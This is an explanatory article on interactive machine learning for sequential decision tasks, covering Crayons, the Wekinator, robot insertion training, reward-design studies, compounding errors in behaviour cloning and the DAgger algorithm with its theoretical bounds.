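# Interactive machine learning for sequential decision tasks: how people and models train together

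## What is interactive machine learning, and what makes the coupling close?

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model by repeatedly looking at its output, responding to it, and seeing the model change soon afterwards. In most machine learning, people collect and label a dataset, specialists fit a model to it, and the people who supplied the data see the result much later, if at all. Researchers first tried the interactive approach on labelling problems, such as marking which pixels of a photograph show skin. They now also use it for sequential decision tasks, such as driving or fitting a plug into a socket, in which each decision affects the situations that follow.

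A project on protein structures shows the difference in practice. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) retells the case of machine-learning specialists who worked with biochemists to sort proteins into groups. The specialists ran a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, and took the result to a meeting. The biochemists objected to particulars, such as two proteins that belonged apart or a cluster that was too small. The specialists then adjusted the algorithm's parameters to respect the objections and brought a new clustering to the next meeting, so each round of advice required a meeting. The team eventually got frustrated and wrote algorithms that could apply a new constraint immediately, which let a person go through many alternative clusterings in one sitting.

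Amershi and colleagues describe model updates in interactive machine learning as rapid (the model changes immediately after a person's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (the change is small). These properties let people see how their input affects the model, so even those with no training in machine learning can steer it by trial and error.

They also make the person and the model hard to study separately. A biochemist's second constraint depends on the clustering that the first one produced. With a different algorithm, the clustering would have been different, and so would the biochemist's objection. A researcher can replay the recorded inputs to a second algorithm, but the person gave those inputs in response to the first algorithm's mistakes. Close coupling means that the person's next input depends on what the model just did, and the model's next behaviour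 depends on that input.

### Crayons and the Wekinator

The phrase "interactive machine learning" appeared in the title of a University of Waikato report by Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) on letting users build classifiers. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University brought it into the study of human-computer interaction with *Interactive machine learning* (2003), which proposed a loop of training, viewing and correcting. Their paper *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* goes through a full cycle of this loop in their tool, Crayons.

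Suppose a designer wants a program that tracks hands in camera images. The designer loads a photograph of a hand, creates two "crayons" named Skin and Background, and paints a few strokes with each. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels, applies it to every pixel, and shows the result as a semi-transparent tint over the photograph. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints skin over the parts it missed. The second classifier finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. Another round of strokes corrects most of the remaining errors.

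Fails and Olsen judged that retraining had to take one to three seconds for this to feel interactive, on as many as 200,000 painted pixels with 150 measurements each. They ruled out neural networks as far too slow and used decision trees. To save time, their algorithm looks for a place to split the data only among the middle fifth of each measurement's values. They accepted a somewhat weaker classifier because the designer could correct it quickly. Five briefly trained users took an average of 5 minutes 20 seconds to get a skin classifier to 98% agreement with a hand-labelled reference, and 39 seconds to do the same with a laser-spot classifier. Users who checked the result after painting a little finished sooner than those who painted a lot between checks. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five people are too few for statistics, but the pattern makes sense, because a stroke on a visible mistake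 gives the classifier information it lacked, while many of the strokes that people paint in advance cover pixels it already classifies correctly.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) cites a comparison from the other 2003 paper which suggests that speed accounts for less of this than one might expect. Ten users used each of two algorithms to train skin classifiers to 97.5% agreement. They needed about ten and a half minutes with the algorithm that fitted faster, but between three and four minutes with the slower one, which generalised better from the strokes it had. The original study reported no significance tests, though the gap is large. A quick update seems to help only if the updated model is good enough for its remaining mistakes to be worth correcting.

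Biologists now use descendants of Crayons to outline cells and roots in images. Evidence from these labelling tasks is mixed on whether correcting a model as it trains works better than simply labelling for the same length of time. With Cellpose 2.0, which retrains after each corrected image, one annotator drew 167 objects by hand in one category of image, against 663 without the retraining loop, though part of that saving came from starting with a pretrained model. For RootPainter, Sporring reports a comparison in which two annotators spent equal time on correcting a model and on ordinary dense labelling. The corrected models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

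Users of the Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds, changed more of their behavior than Crayons users, who changed where they painted. A Wekinator user makes a few gestures, specifies a sound for each, trains the model, and then plays it and listens. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, watched 21 students build instruments this way. Retraining took a few seconds at most, and students retrained about four times per task. Ten wrote that they had learned to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some worked out that each class needs roughly the same number of examples, which the course had not covered.

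Twelve students changed the gestures they used, either because the model failed to learn the original ones or because it did something unexpected that they liked. This is harmless with a musical instrument, which has no correct behaviour, but when the task is fixed, a teacher who settles for what the model learns easily lowers the standard. A model's errors can also lead the teacher to improve. A professional cellist in the same research found that her model kept confusing two bowing strokes, re-examined her playing, and concluded that her technique did not separate them clearly. She corrected it, and both the model and the sound improved.

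The cellist's sessions also show why standard tests can fail. She rated each version of her models from 1 to 10, and Fiebrink and colleagues compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy, which measures how well a model does on held-out portions of its training data. In four of the six tasks with enough versions to compare, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74. In one of these four, the cellist had at first mislabelled every example of one class. The data were easy to fit and the held-out portion contained the same error, so the accuracy looked fine even though the model was useless, which she discovered by playing.

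### Neighbouring terms

In one-off labelling, annotators label the data once and never see the model, so its behaviour can't influence them. In active learning, by contrast, the learning algorithm chooses which examples people label, often those it is least certain about. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, sort approaches by who controls the process. The system has control in active learning and a human expert has control in "machine teaching", while interactive learning involves a closer exchange between the human and the system. They use "human in the loop" as the umbrella term for all three.

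Active and interactive learning are separate ideas that a system can combine. Crayons let users decide where to paint, and a later Brigham Young thesis, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, compared seven active-learning techniques for pointing users to useful pixels. Active learning can also happen without close interaction, as when an annotator answers a model's queries without ever seeing what it does with the answers. People who teach a robot in person tend to dislike a constant stream of questions.

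Definitions of interactive learning differ. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, call it "an active machine learning technique". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reverses Mosqueira-Rey's ordering by treating human-in-the-loop learning as the most common form of interactive learning. *Interactive Training* (2025) uses the phrase for people or AI agents intervening during a training run.

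It is therefore safer to look at how the person and the learning system influence each other than to rely on the label. For robots, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues set three conditions in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*: the robot gets better at its task through the interaction, the person influences the robot's behaviour, and the robot influences the person's input. A robot that runs a ready-made sentiment classifier while it talks to people does not meet these conditions, even though it contains a learned model and deals with humans. It would meet them if the classifier trained during the conversation on how people respond to the robot's actions.

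Users can prompt Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects in images, by clicking repeatedly until the outline is right. Sporring points out that the clicks improve the outline without updating the model's parameters. The exchange is interactive in the everyday sense, but it is interactive learning only if something carries over to the next image.

### A scale of coupling

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale that ranks robot teaching by how often the robot updates. At the lowest level, the robot does not learn from the interaction at all. At the next, it updates once after all the teaching is over, then at intervals within a session, and at the highest level it updates continuously, which they call step coupling. Hybrids mix these levels. Dallas et al. placed 20 studies on the scale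 and found no true step coupling. The closest case was a robot whose gaze made it look as if it were learning. Across several such studies, people adapted to the robot by exaggerating their movements and changing their timing, but this effort was wasted because the robot's behaviour would never improve.

Frequency doesn't capture how much changes in one update or who can start an exchange, and both matter to the person. A simple scale of delay, size and initiative includes them. The protein project, Crayons and HIL-SERL are three systems to place on it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL to train robot arms to assemble computer parts and flip objects in a pan. The arm practises the task, and an operator with a hand controller takes over when it goes wrong. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps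 training the network that drives the arm and periodically sends over a new version. Most of the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training.

| System | Delay before the person can see an effect | Size of one update | Who starts an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein clustering between meetings | Until the next meeting | Large: specialists recompute the whole clustering | The specialists, by presenting a result |
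| Crayons | One to three seconds, by design | Moderate: the classifier retrains on all strokes so far, and labels can change anywhere in the picture | The user, by painting |
| HIL-SERL | None for the takeover itself; for learning, until updated versions reach the arm and add up to a visible change | Small: training adjusts the network a little at a time | The operator, at any moment of an attempt |

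The protein meetings are clearly the loosest arrangement. The other two are harder to rank. HIL-SERL lets the operator step in halfway through an attempt, which is closer coupling than anything in Crayons. But a Crayons user sees the effect of a stroke within seconds, while a HIL-SERL operator may not see the effect of a single takeover at all. Dallas and colleagues note more generally that a teacher notices learning only once the change in behaviour is big enough to observe. The three marks can therefore conflict. If each update is very small, the model may change immediately, but the person will still experience a delay.

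### States, actions and rewards

Plugging in a connector is a realistic example for explaining the remaining terms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), Schoettler, Nair and colleagues trained a robot arm to insert USB and other plugs. *UniIntervene++* (2026) still includes USB insertion among its test tasks, with HIL-SERL as a baseline. Suppose the arm starts with the plug a few centimetres above the socket and has 30 seconds to insert it. At 10 decisions a second, the top rate in Schoettler and colleagues' set-up, one attempt contains up to 300 decisions.

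The **state** is the information available at one instant. In one version of the 2019 experiments it was the gripper's position and the vertical force on it, and in another it was a small greyscale camera image. An **action** is what the arm does next, here a small movement of the gripper. The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A **trajectory** is the full sequence of states and actions from one attempt, and the **horizon**, written $H$, is the number of decisions in it, here 300. The **reward** is a number that scores what happened. For the USB plug, Schoettler and colleagues used 1 if an electrical signal came through the connector and 0 otherwise.

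**Reinforcement learning** means learning a policy by trial and error from the reward. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at decision $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the attempt ends as soon as the plug connects. Success at the hundredth decision is then worth about 0.37 and success at the three-hundredth about 0.05, so the policy has a reason to be quick.

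Many algorithms, including those in the 2019 study, also estimate the value of each action in each state, written $Q(s,a)$. This is the total they expect if the arm takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. It obeys a simple relation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. The value of moving now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. The movement that completes the connection has a value of 1, a good movement just before it 0.99, and so on back towards the start. This is one way to tackle credit assignment, the problem of working out which of the 300 movements deserve credit for the result.

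But the arm has to succeed sometimes before there is any reward to pass back. An error of one millimetre could make the insertion fail consistently, so random movements rarely earn a reward. On the hardest of the three connectors Schoettler and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, even with a hand-designed reward for getting closer. Building people's knowledge into a controller beforehand made the difference. A simple hand-written controller succeeded in 52% of 25 attempts. When the policy learned only corrections to that controller's movements, the better of their two algorithms succeeded in 100% of attempts, and in 76% when they shifted the target by a millimetre.

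People can also supply knowledge during training, for example through the reward. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that moves a synthesiser's settings one step at a time while a sound designer provides the reward by marking moves as good or bad. A typical session had about 235 marks, which is very little data for reinforcement learning.

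The other main route is **imitation learning**, in which the policy learns from the actions of a person or some other expert. Its simplest form is **behaviour cloning**. A person drives the arm through the insertion with a joystick while the computer records every state together with the action the person chose. One 30-second demonstration gives 300 such pairs, and 25 demonstrations (Luo and colleagues usually collected 20 to 30) would give 7,500. The algorithm then fits a network $\pi_\theta$ to predict the action from the state, for example by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of

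$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$$

over the recorded pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, of the same kind that Crayons used to predict a label from a pixel.

Crayons and the arm differ once the policy runs. Mislabelling a pixel in Crayons doesn't change the next pixel, but if the arm drifts two millimetres to the left, the error changes its next state, possibly to one that no demonstration contains, and this is how errors compound. Researchers call data from situations that the current policy brought about on-policy data. Demonstrations recorded before training contain none, whereas an operator who watches the arm and takes over when it drifts is responding to those situations.

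## Why are sequential decisions harder to teach than labels?

On paper, a policy takes the same steps as a classifier: someone defines the task, collects data, labels them, trains a model and checks it. For a skin classifier and the plug-inserting arm, the work at each step looks like this:

| Step | Skin classifier | Policy for inserting a plug |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Name the classes | Choose what the arm senses, which movements it can make and what counts as success |
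| Collect data | Gather photographs | Record demonstrations or let the arm practise; the data depend on who is in control |
| Label | Mark pixels as skin or background | Supply an action for each state, or a reward that scores what happens |
| Train | Fit the classifier to a fixed set of labels | The same in behaviour cloning; in reinforcement learning, alternate between acting and fitting |
| Check | Count errors on held-out pixels | Run whole attempts and see how they end |

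Even defining a sequential task takes more judgement than defining a set of labels. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a long list of actions slows learning, while a short one can rule out good performance. Very low-level actions force the policy to learn things a designer could have supplied, and very high-level ones prevent fine adjustments.

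Labels also stay useful longer than data for training a policy. If a pixel shows skin, the label "skin" stays correct whichever classifier a team trains, so the team can reuse it for years. But when a policy changes, it reaches different states, which the old data may not cover.

### How errors compound

Habits from labelling are most misleading when people check a model. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy for a driving game. A person drove round the track while the computer recorded screenshots and steering angles, and linear regression learned to predict the angle from the screenshot. The policy's error on held-out screenshots was close to its training error, which is normally a good sign. But when it steered the car, it failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this.

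The person had driven well, so most of the screenshots showed the middle of the road. A small steering error moves the car off-center, where the view looks less like the training data and another error is more likely. The held-out screenshots couldn't reveal the problem because they all came from the person's driving.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon $H$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates this number. Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total loss over $H$ decisions and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's.

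As long as the policy has agreed with the expert at every decision, it is in states that the expert would also have reached, and it has incurred no extra cost. The chance that it has slipped by a given decision is at most the sum of the chances at each decision so far, which is at most $H\varepsilon$. From the slip onwards, assume the worst: every decision costs 1 more than the expert's would. The expected extra cost at any one decision is then at most $H\varepsilon$, and adding up all $H$ decisions gives

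$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ is the number of chances to make an error, and the other is the number of decisions that one error can make wrong. A classifier that labels $H$ unrelated pictures also has $H$ chances to make an error, but each error makes only one label wrong, so it makes $H\varepsilon$ errors on average.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the simple case in which the policy errs with the same probability at every decision and never recovers from its first error. The expected number of wrong steps is

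$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1),$$

where each term multiplies the chance that the first error comes at decision $t$ by the number of decisions from then to the end.

With 300 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the connector task would contain 0.3 errors on average if each decision were an independent label. If the model can't recover from an error, the average would be about 41 wrong steps. (The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ gives 90 because it ignores that later errors leave fewer decisions to go wrong.) About 74% of attempts would contain no errors, and the other 26% would have an average of 158 wrong steps. Doubling the horizon to 600 decisions would double the independent errors to 0.6 but raise the average number of wrong steps to about 149.

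This is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do reach the quadratic rate, but that one error does little harm if the expert could recover from it within a few steps. For example, the arm can easily bring back a plug that drifts in free air, but it can't continue after bending a pin. If the arm needed five steps to recover from each error, the 300 decisions would contain about 1.5 wrong steps instead of 41. But the policy has to know how to recover, and someone who rarely drifts demonstrates few recoveries. DAgger, the method proposed in the 2011 paper, addresses this by having the expert label states that the learner itself reached.

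Behaviour cloning can still do well on a particular task despite the bound. Ross and Bagnell's example assumes a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would learn that example perfectly from a single demonstration. They also constructed other problems on which quadratic growth is unavoidable, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can even grow exponentially for certain smooth policies.

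### Late consequences and many right answers

Suppose the arm tilts the plug slightly at decision 40 and the plug jams at decision 250. The force sensor registers the jam, and the reward records that the attempt failed, but neither identifies decision 40 as the cause. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the delay between a decision and its result grows. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem for drives that last minutes or hours, where much of the value depends on whether the car arrives.

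An algorithm can identify which decisions mattered by comparing attempts, but it may need many of them. Suppose an early tilt lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%. By conventional statistical standards, detecting this from outcomes alone would take nearly 400 attempts with the tilt and as many without it. At 30 seconds each, those attempts would take more than six hours and test only one decision out of 300.

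Actual algorithms are usually more efficient because value estimates such as $Q(s,a)$ pool experience from similar states. A person who sees the tilt can object within a second or two, but the algorithm then has to work out which of the last few actions they objected to.

A single decision in a sequence often has no fixed right answer. When someone labels skin in an image, each pixel either shows skin or doesn't, except at blurred edges. But a plug can reach a socket from the left or the right, and a movement that suits one route may ruin the other. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* gives the example of a video-game character that can go right or down from its starting point. Going right is better because that route is shorter and safer, but a viewer can see this only by comparing the two complete routes.

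Treating demonstrated actions as labels is risky because more than one action can be acceptable in the same situation. If half the demonstrators steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, a network that minimises squared error learns the average and steers straight into the obstacle. The error rate $\varepsilon$ also becomes harder to interpret, because a policy that goes left where the expert went right may disagree with the expert on dozens of decisions without making a mistake.

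### Too many decisions to label

Crayons users could label thousands of pixels with a few strokes, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same class. The nearest equivalent for actions is a demonstration. At ten decisions a second, a 30-second demonstration labels 300 decisions, but only in states that the demonstrator visits. Judging the policy's own decisions one by one takes far longer, and an hour of practice produces 36,000 of them.

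Even a toy problem can produce more decisions than a person has time to judge. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes one set of experiments in which each training run had 5,000 attempts of 200 decisions, or a million decisions. A computer finished a run in 3 to 11 minutes, but a person judging one decision per second would need about 278 hours.

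The size of the state space also matters. The agent in those experiments moved around a 6 × 6 grid and was either hungry or not and thirsty or not, so there were only 144 possible states, and a patient person could write down a good action for each. When the state is a camera image, hardly any state occurs twice, so the policy has to generalise from the few decisions a person looks at.

### Why the reward needs people too

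With a reward function, a person specifies once what counts as good, and the computer applies that rule to millions of decisions. For the USB plug, the rule was a simple electrical check. But a reward that arrives only on success is hard to learn from, so designers often add points for promising behaviour along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, is easy to get wrong.

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for the hungry and thirsty agent. All of them had experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and more than half were PhD students. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty with a 10% chance at each step, and the goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to assign a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and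 thirst, choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and train agents to test their choices.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain the results. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

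One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking of states sounds reasonable. The algorithm maximises the total, and an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at nearly every step without risking thirst on the way to the food.

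Most participants (83%) reasoned in this way about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. So people who write rewards, like people who label actions, can mistakenly judge decisions one at a time when their value depends on the sequence. The shaping was also unnecessary, since any of the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

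People who design a reward by trial and error can also fit it too closely to one algorithm. In one study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), another reward they had tried did clearly better than their submission when tested with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is lenient, since doing better with one algorithm is enough.

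The computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, so a reward's success under one discount factor barely predicted its success under the other. In another experiment, the same reward kept agents free of hunger for about 232,000 of a million training steps with one algorithm and 107 steps with another.

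This matters because people usually design rewards by trial and error. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Knox and colleagues found the same in autonomous driving research, where all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on autonomous driving and found serious flaws in their reward functions. For nine of the functions, they could compute the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total.

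Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate above which each reward function favoured leaving the car parked. All nine rates were at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the reward functions was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Because a heavy crash penalty might teach the car to stay still, they suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

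Better feedback may help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and each clip's total reward under their current weights. Six also saw a score for how well those totals matched the expert's preferences.

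Agents trained on the six rewards designed with the score landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample included very few people. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The score saved only a little work, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

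### Are people always in the loop?

Trial-and-error reward design is a slow kind of interactive machine learning in which the designer watches an agent, changes the reward, retrains the agent and watches again. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning always has people in the loop, even if the finished agent works alone.

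A project can be divided into four phases. During development, people define the problem, including the states, actions and reward. During learning, people can give feedback, advice or demonstrations. Domain experts then evaluate the policy and may send it back for more training or a new problem definition. After deployment, people decide where to use the agent and whether it should go on learning.

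This is hard to dispute, partly because it is so broad. By this standard, someone who writes a reward and returns only to collect the trained policy is in the loop, and so is someone who names the classes for a classifier. Close coupling also requires people to respond to the policy while it learns. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that such responses help with problems like slow learning, but they acknowledge that reinforcement learning has succeeded without them in drug discovery, robot manipulation and the control of stratospheric balloons.

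Board games provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn to make sequential decisions without people during training. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Nobody demonstrated moves or judged positions for it. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

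Go is a sequential task in which a game can last hundreds of moves, the result comes only at the end, and many positions have several good moves. But self-play continually generates on-policy data, so a program that gets into bad positions also gets practice at playing them. Over millions of games, the effect of a good move shows up despite the noise, and the rules determine every winner correctly and automatically. Language models that practise on problems with automatically checkable answers have some of the same advantages.

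A robot arm can't easily copy this. At 30 seconds an attempt, one arm would need more than four and a half years to make 4.9 million attempts. A simulator could shorten that if it reproduced friction and contact well enough for the policy to work on a real socket. The Gradient's article says more generally that successes in both reinforcement and imitation learning often depend on simulators and large amounts of data. Taylor leaves out board games and Atari and considers only tasks with real-world consequences. That restriction is reasonable, but it means the case for human involvement depends on features that many real-world tasks have and Go lacks.

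### Which features of a task matter

Whether training can do without a person depends largely on whether the learner can practise safely and with few resources, and whether a program can check the result. The harm from an uncorrected mistake depends partly on how long its effects last. Bagnell suggests reading the horizon in the error bound as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the whole attempt.

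| Task | Cheap, safe practice? | Can a program check the result? | How far can a mistake carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, millions of games | Yes, by the rules | To the end of the game |
| USB insertion | Limited: real attempts take time and wear out parts | Yes, by an electrical signal | A few steps in free air; to the end if the plug jams |
| Driving on public roads | No | Partly: arrival and crashes, but not everything that passengers and other road users care about | From a brief swerve to a crash |
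| Exploring synthesiser sounds | Safe, but someone has to listen | No, it depends on the designer's taste | Usually a few steps, since the designer can change the setting back |

The length of a task is, on its own, a poor guide to how much human involvement training requires. A program can learn Go without a person involved in training, even though one bad move can lose the game. Mistakes in sound design are trivial, but the program that Scurto and colleagues built for it needs a person throughout because it has no other source of reward.

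Driving is hard to teach partly because a reward would have to combine many concerns. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear and passenger comfort among these, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators may weigh them differently. A simulator can provide practice, but it can't determine how much discomfort is acceptable for a faster journey.

USB insertion falls in between. The electrical signal is a reliable reward, but a robot arm that practises alone may never trigger it. If a person guides the plug into the socket a few times, the algorithm has successes to learn from, and it can then use the signal to score thousands of further attempts without anyone watching.

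## Would more demonstrations do, or must a person respond to the learner?

If demonstrations show too few recoveries from mistakes, a team can record many more demonstrations and hope that they cover more situations. The team can also let the learner act and have a person supply the right action for the situations it reaches. Supplying each of these answers usually takes more effort than demonstrating one more step, and theorists disagree about when the extra effort is worthwhile.

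### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the standard method for asking. Ross and colleagues set it out in a few lines, where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner's policy in round $i$:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, run the mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$ for one or more attempts.
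3. Have the expert give the right action for every state these attempts reached: $\mathcal{D}_i = \{(s, \pi^*(s))\}$.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones: $\mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_i$.
5. Train $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on all of $\mathcal{D}$, and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep whichever policy does best on validation.

The formula in step 2 means that control switches between the expert and the learner, although it looks like an average of their actions, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. At each decision, the expert has control with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner has it otherwise. Setting $\beta_1 = 1$ makes the first round an ordinary demonstration. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control from the second round on often worked best.

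In step 3 the expert labels a state even if the learner was in control there, and the label doesn't change that attempt. The expert therefore has to label situations that they would never have got into. Such labels helped in Super Mario Bros., one of Ross and colleagues' test games, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration began from that position, and further demonstrations didn't help. Under DAgger the learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those states with a way out, and later policies got free.

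They also tested the method with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a driving game, on a track that floats in space. A linear policy chose the steering five times a second from a tiny image of the game, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. As in Bagnell's driving game, extra laps by the expert did not improve behaviour cloning. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters, although it covers one track and a very simple policy.

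### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action does if the expert acts from then on. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected loss from decision $t$ to the end of the attempt if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later decision. The recoverability parameter is the largest extra loss that a single action can cause:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\left[\,Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\right].$$

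A small $\mu$ means that slips are easy to repair. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert, measured in the states the *learner* reaches. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \varepsilon.$$

To see why, suppose the learner makes the first $t$ decisions of an attempt and the expert makes the rest. Raising $t$ from $0$ to $H$ one step at a time hands every decision from the expert to the learner. Each handover leaves the expected result unchanged if the learner would choose what the expert would, and otherwise worsens it by at most $\mu$. Adding up the $H$ handovers gives the bound.

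For the connector, if a slip loses about five steps, then $\mu = 5$, and the bound for 300 decisions at a 0.1% error rate is the earlier figure of 1.5 wrong steps. At 600 decisions the bound is 3, because it grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square. If a slip can ruin the rest of the attempt, $\mu$ is close to 300 and the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

A small $\mu$ doesn't necessarily help a cloned policy, because the policy's error rate could be 0.1% in the operator's states and far higher in the states it reaches itself. DAgger's extra labels are meant to lower the error rate in those states.

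Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can produce a policy that does well in the states it reaches itself. They treat each round as a turn in an online learning problem, where a "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Training on all the data so far is no-regret under suitable conditions on the loss. DAgger measures each round's loss in the states that the round's own policy reached, so if the average loss is low, at least one policy must do well in its own states.

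This requires some policy to fit the expert's answers across all the rounds. The number of rounds required grows roughly as $\mu H$, which is on the order of 1,500 for the connector, though Super Tux Kart needed only 15. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes unlimited attempts in each round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that the bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data, and that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

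### The case for behaviour cloning

The $H^2$ bound describes what behaviour cloning might do at a given error rate, but not whether interaction would do better with the same number of expert attempts. Rajaraman and colleagues compared the two on problems with a finite number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$, and let the learner query the expert freely during $N$ attempts. On the worst problems, every method loses at least about $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ compared with the expert. Behaviour cloning on $N$ recorded demonstrations achieves the same rate, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case.

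Their argument concerns states that the learner never visits in training. The learner has no information about what the expert would do there or where each action leads, so its choice is arbitrary, and in a hard enough problem a wrong choice ruins the rest of the attempt. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, because the learner cannot recover from mistakes in such a problem, so $\mu$ is about as large as $H$. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that knowing where each action leads improves the dependence on the horizon by at least a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. An accurate simulator can therefore help on problems where access to the expert does not.

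Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and questioned whether behaviour cloning has a problem with long horizons at all. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for training language models. It picks the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $i$ runs over $n$ demonstrations. The loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to the action the expert took.

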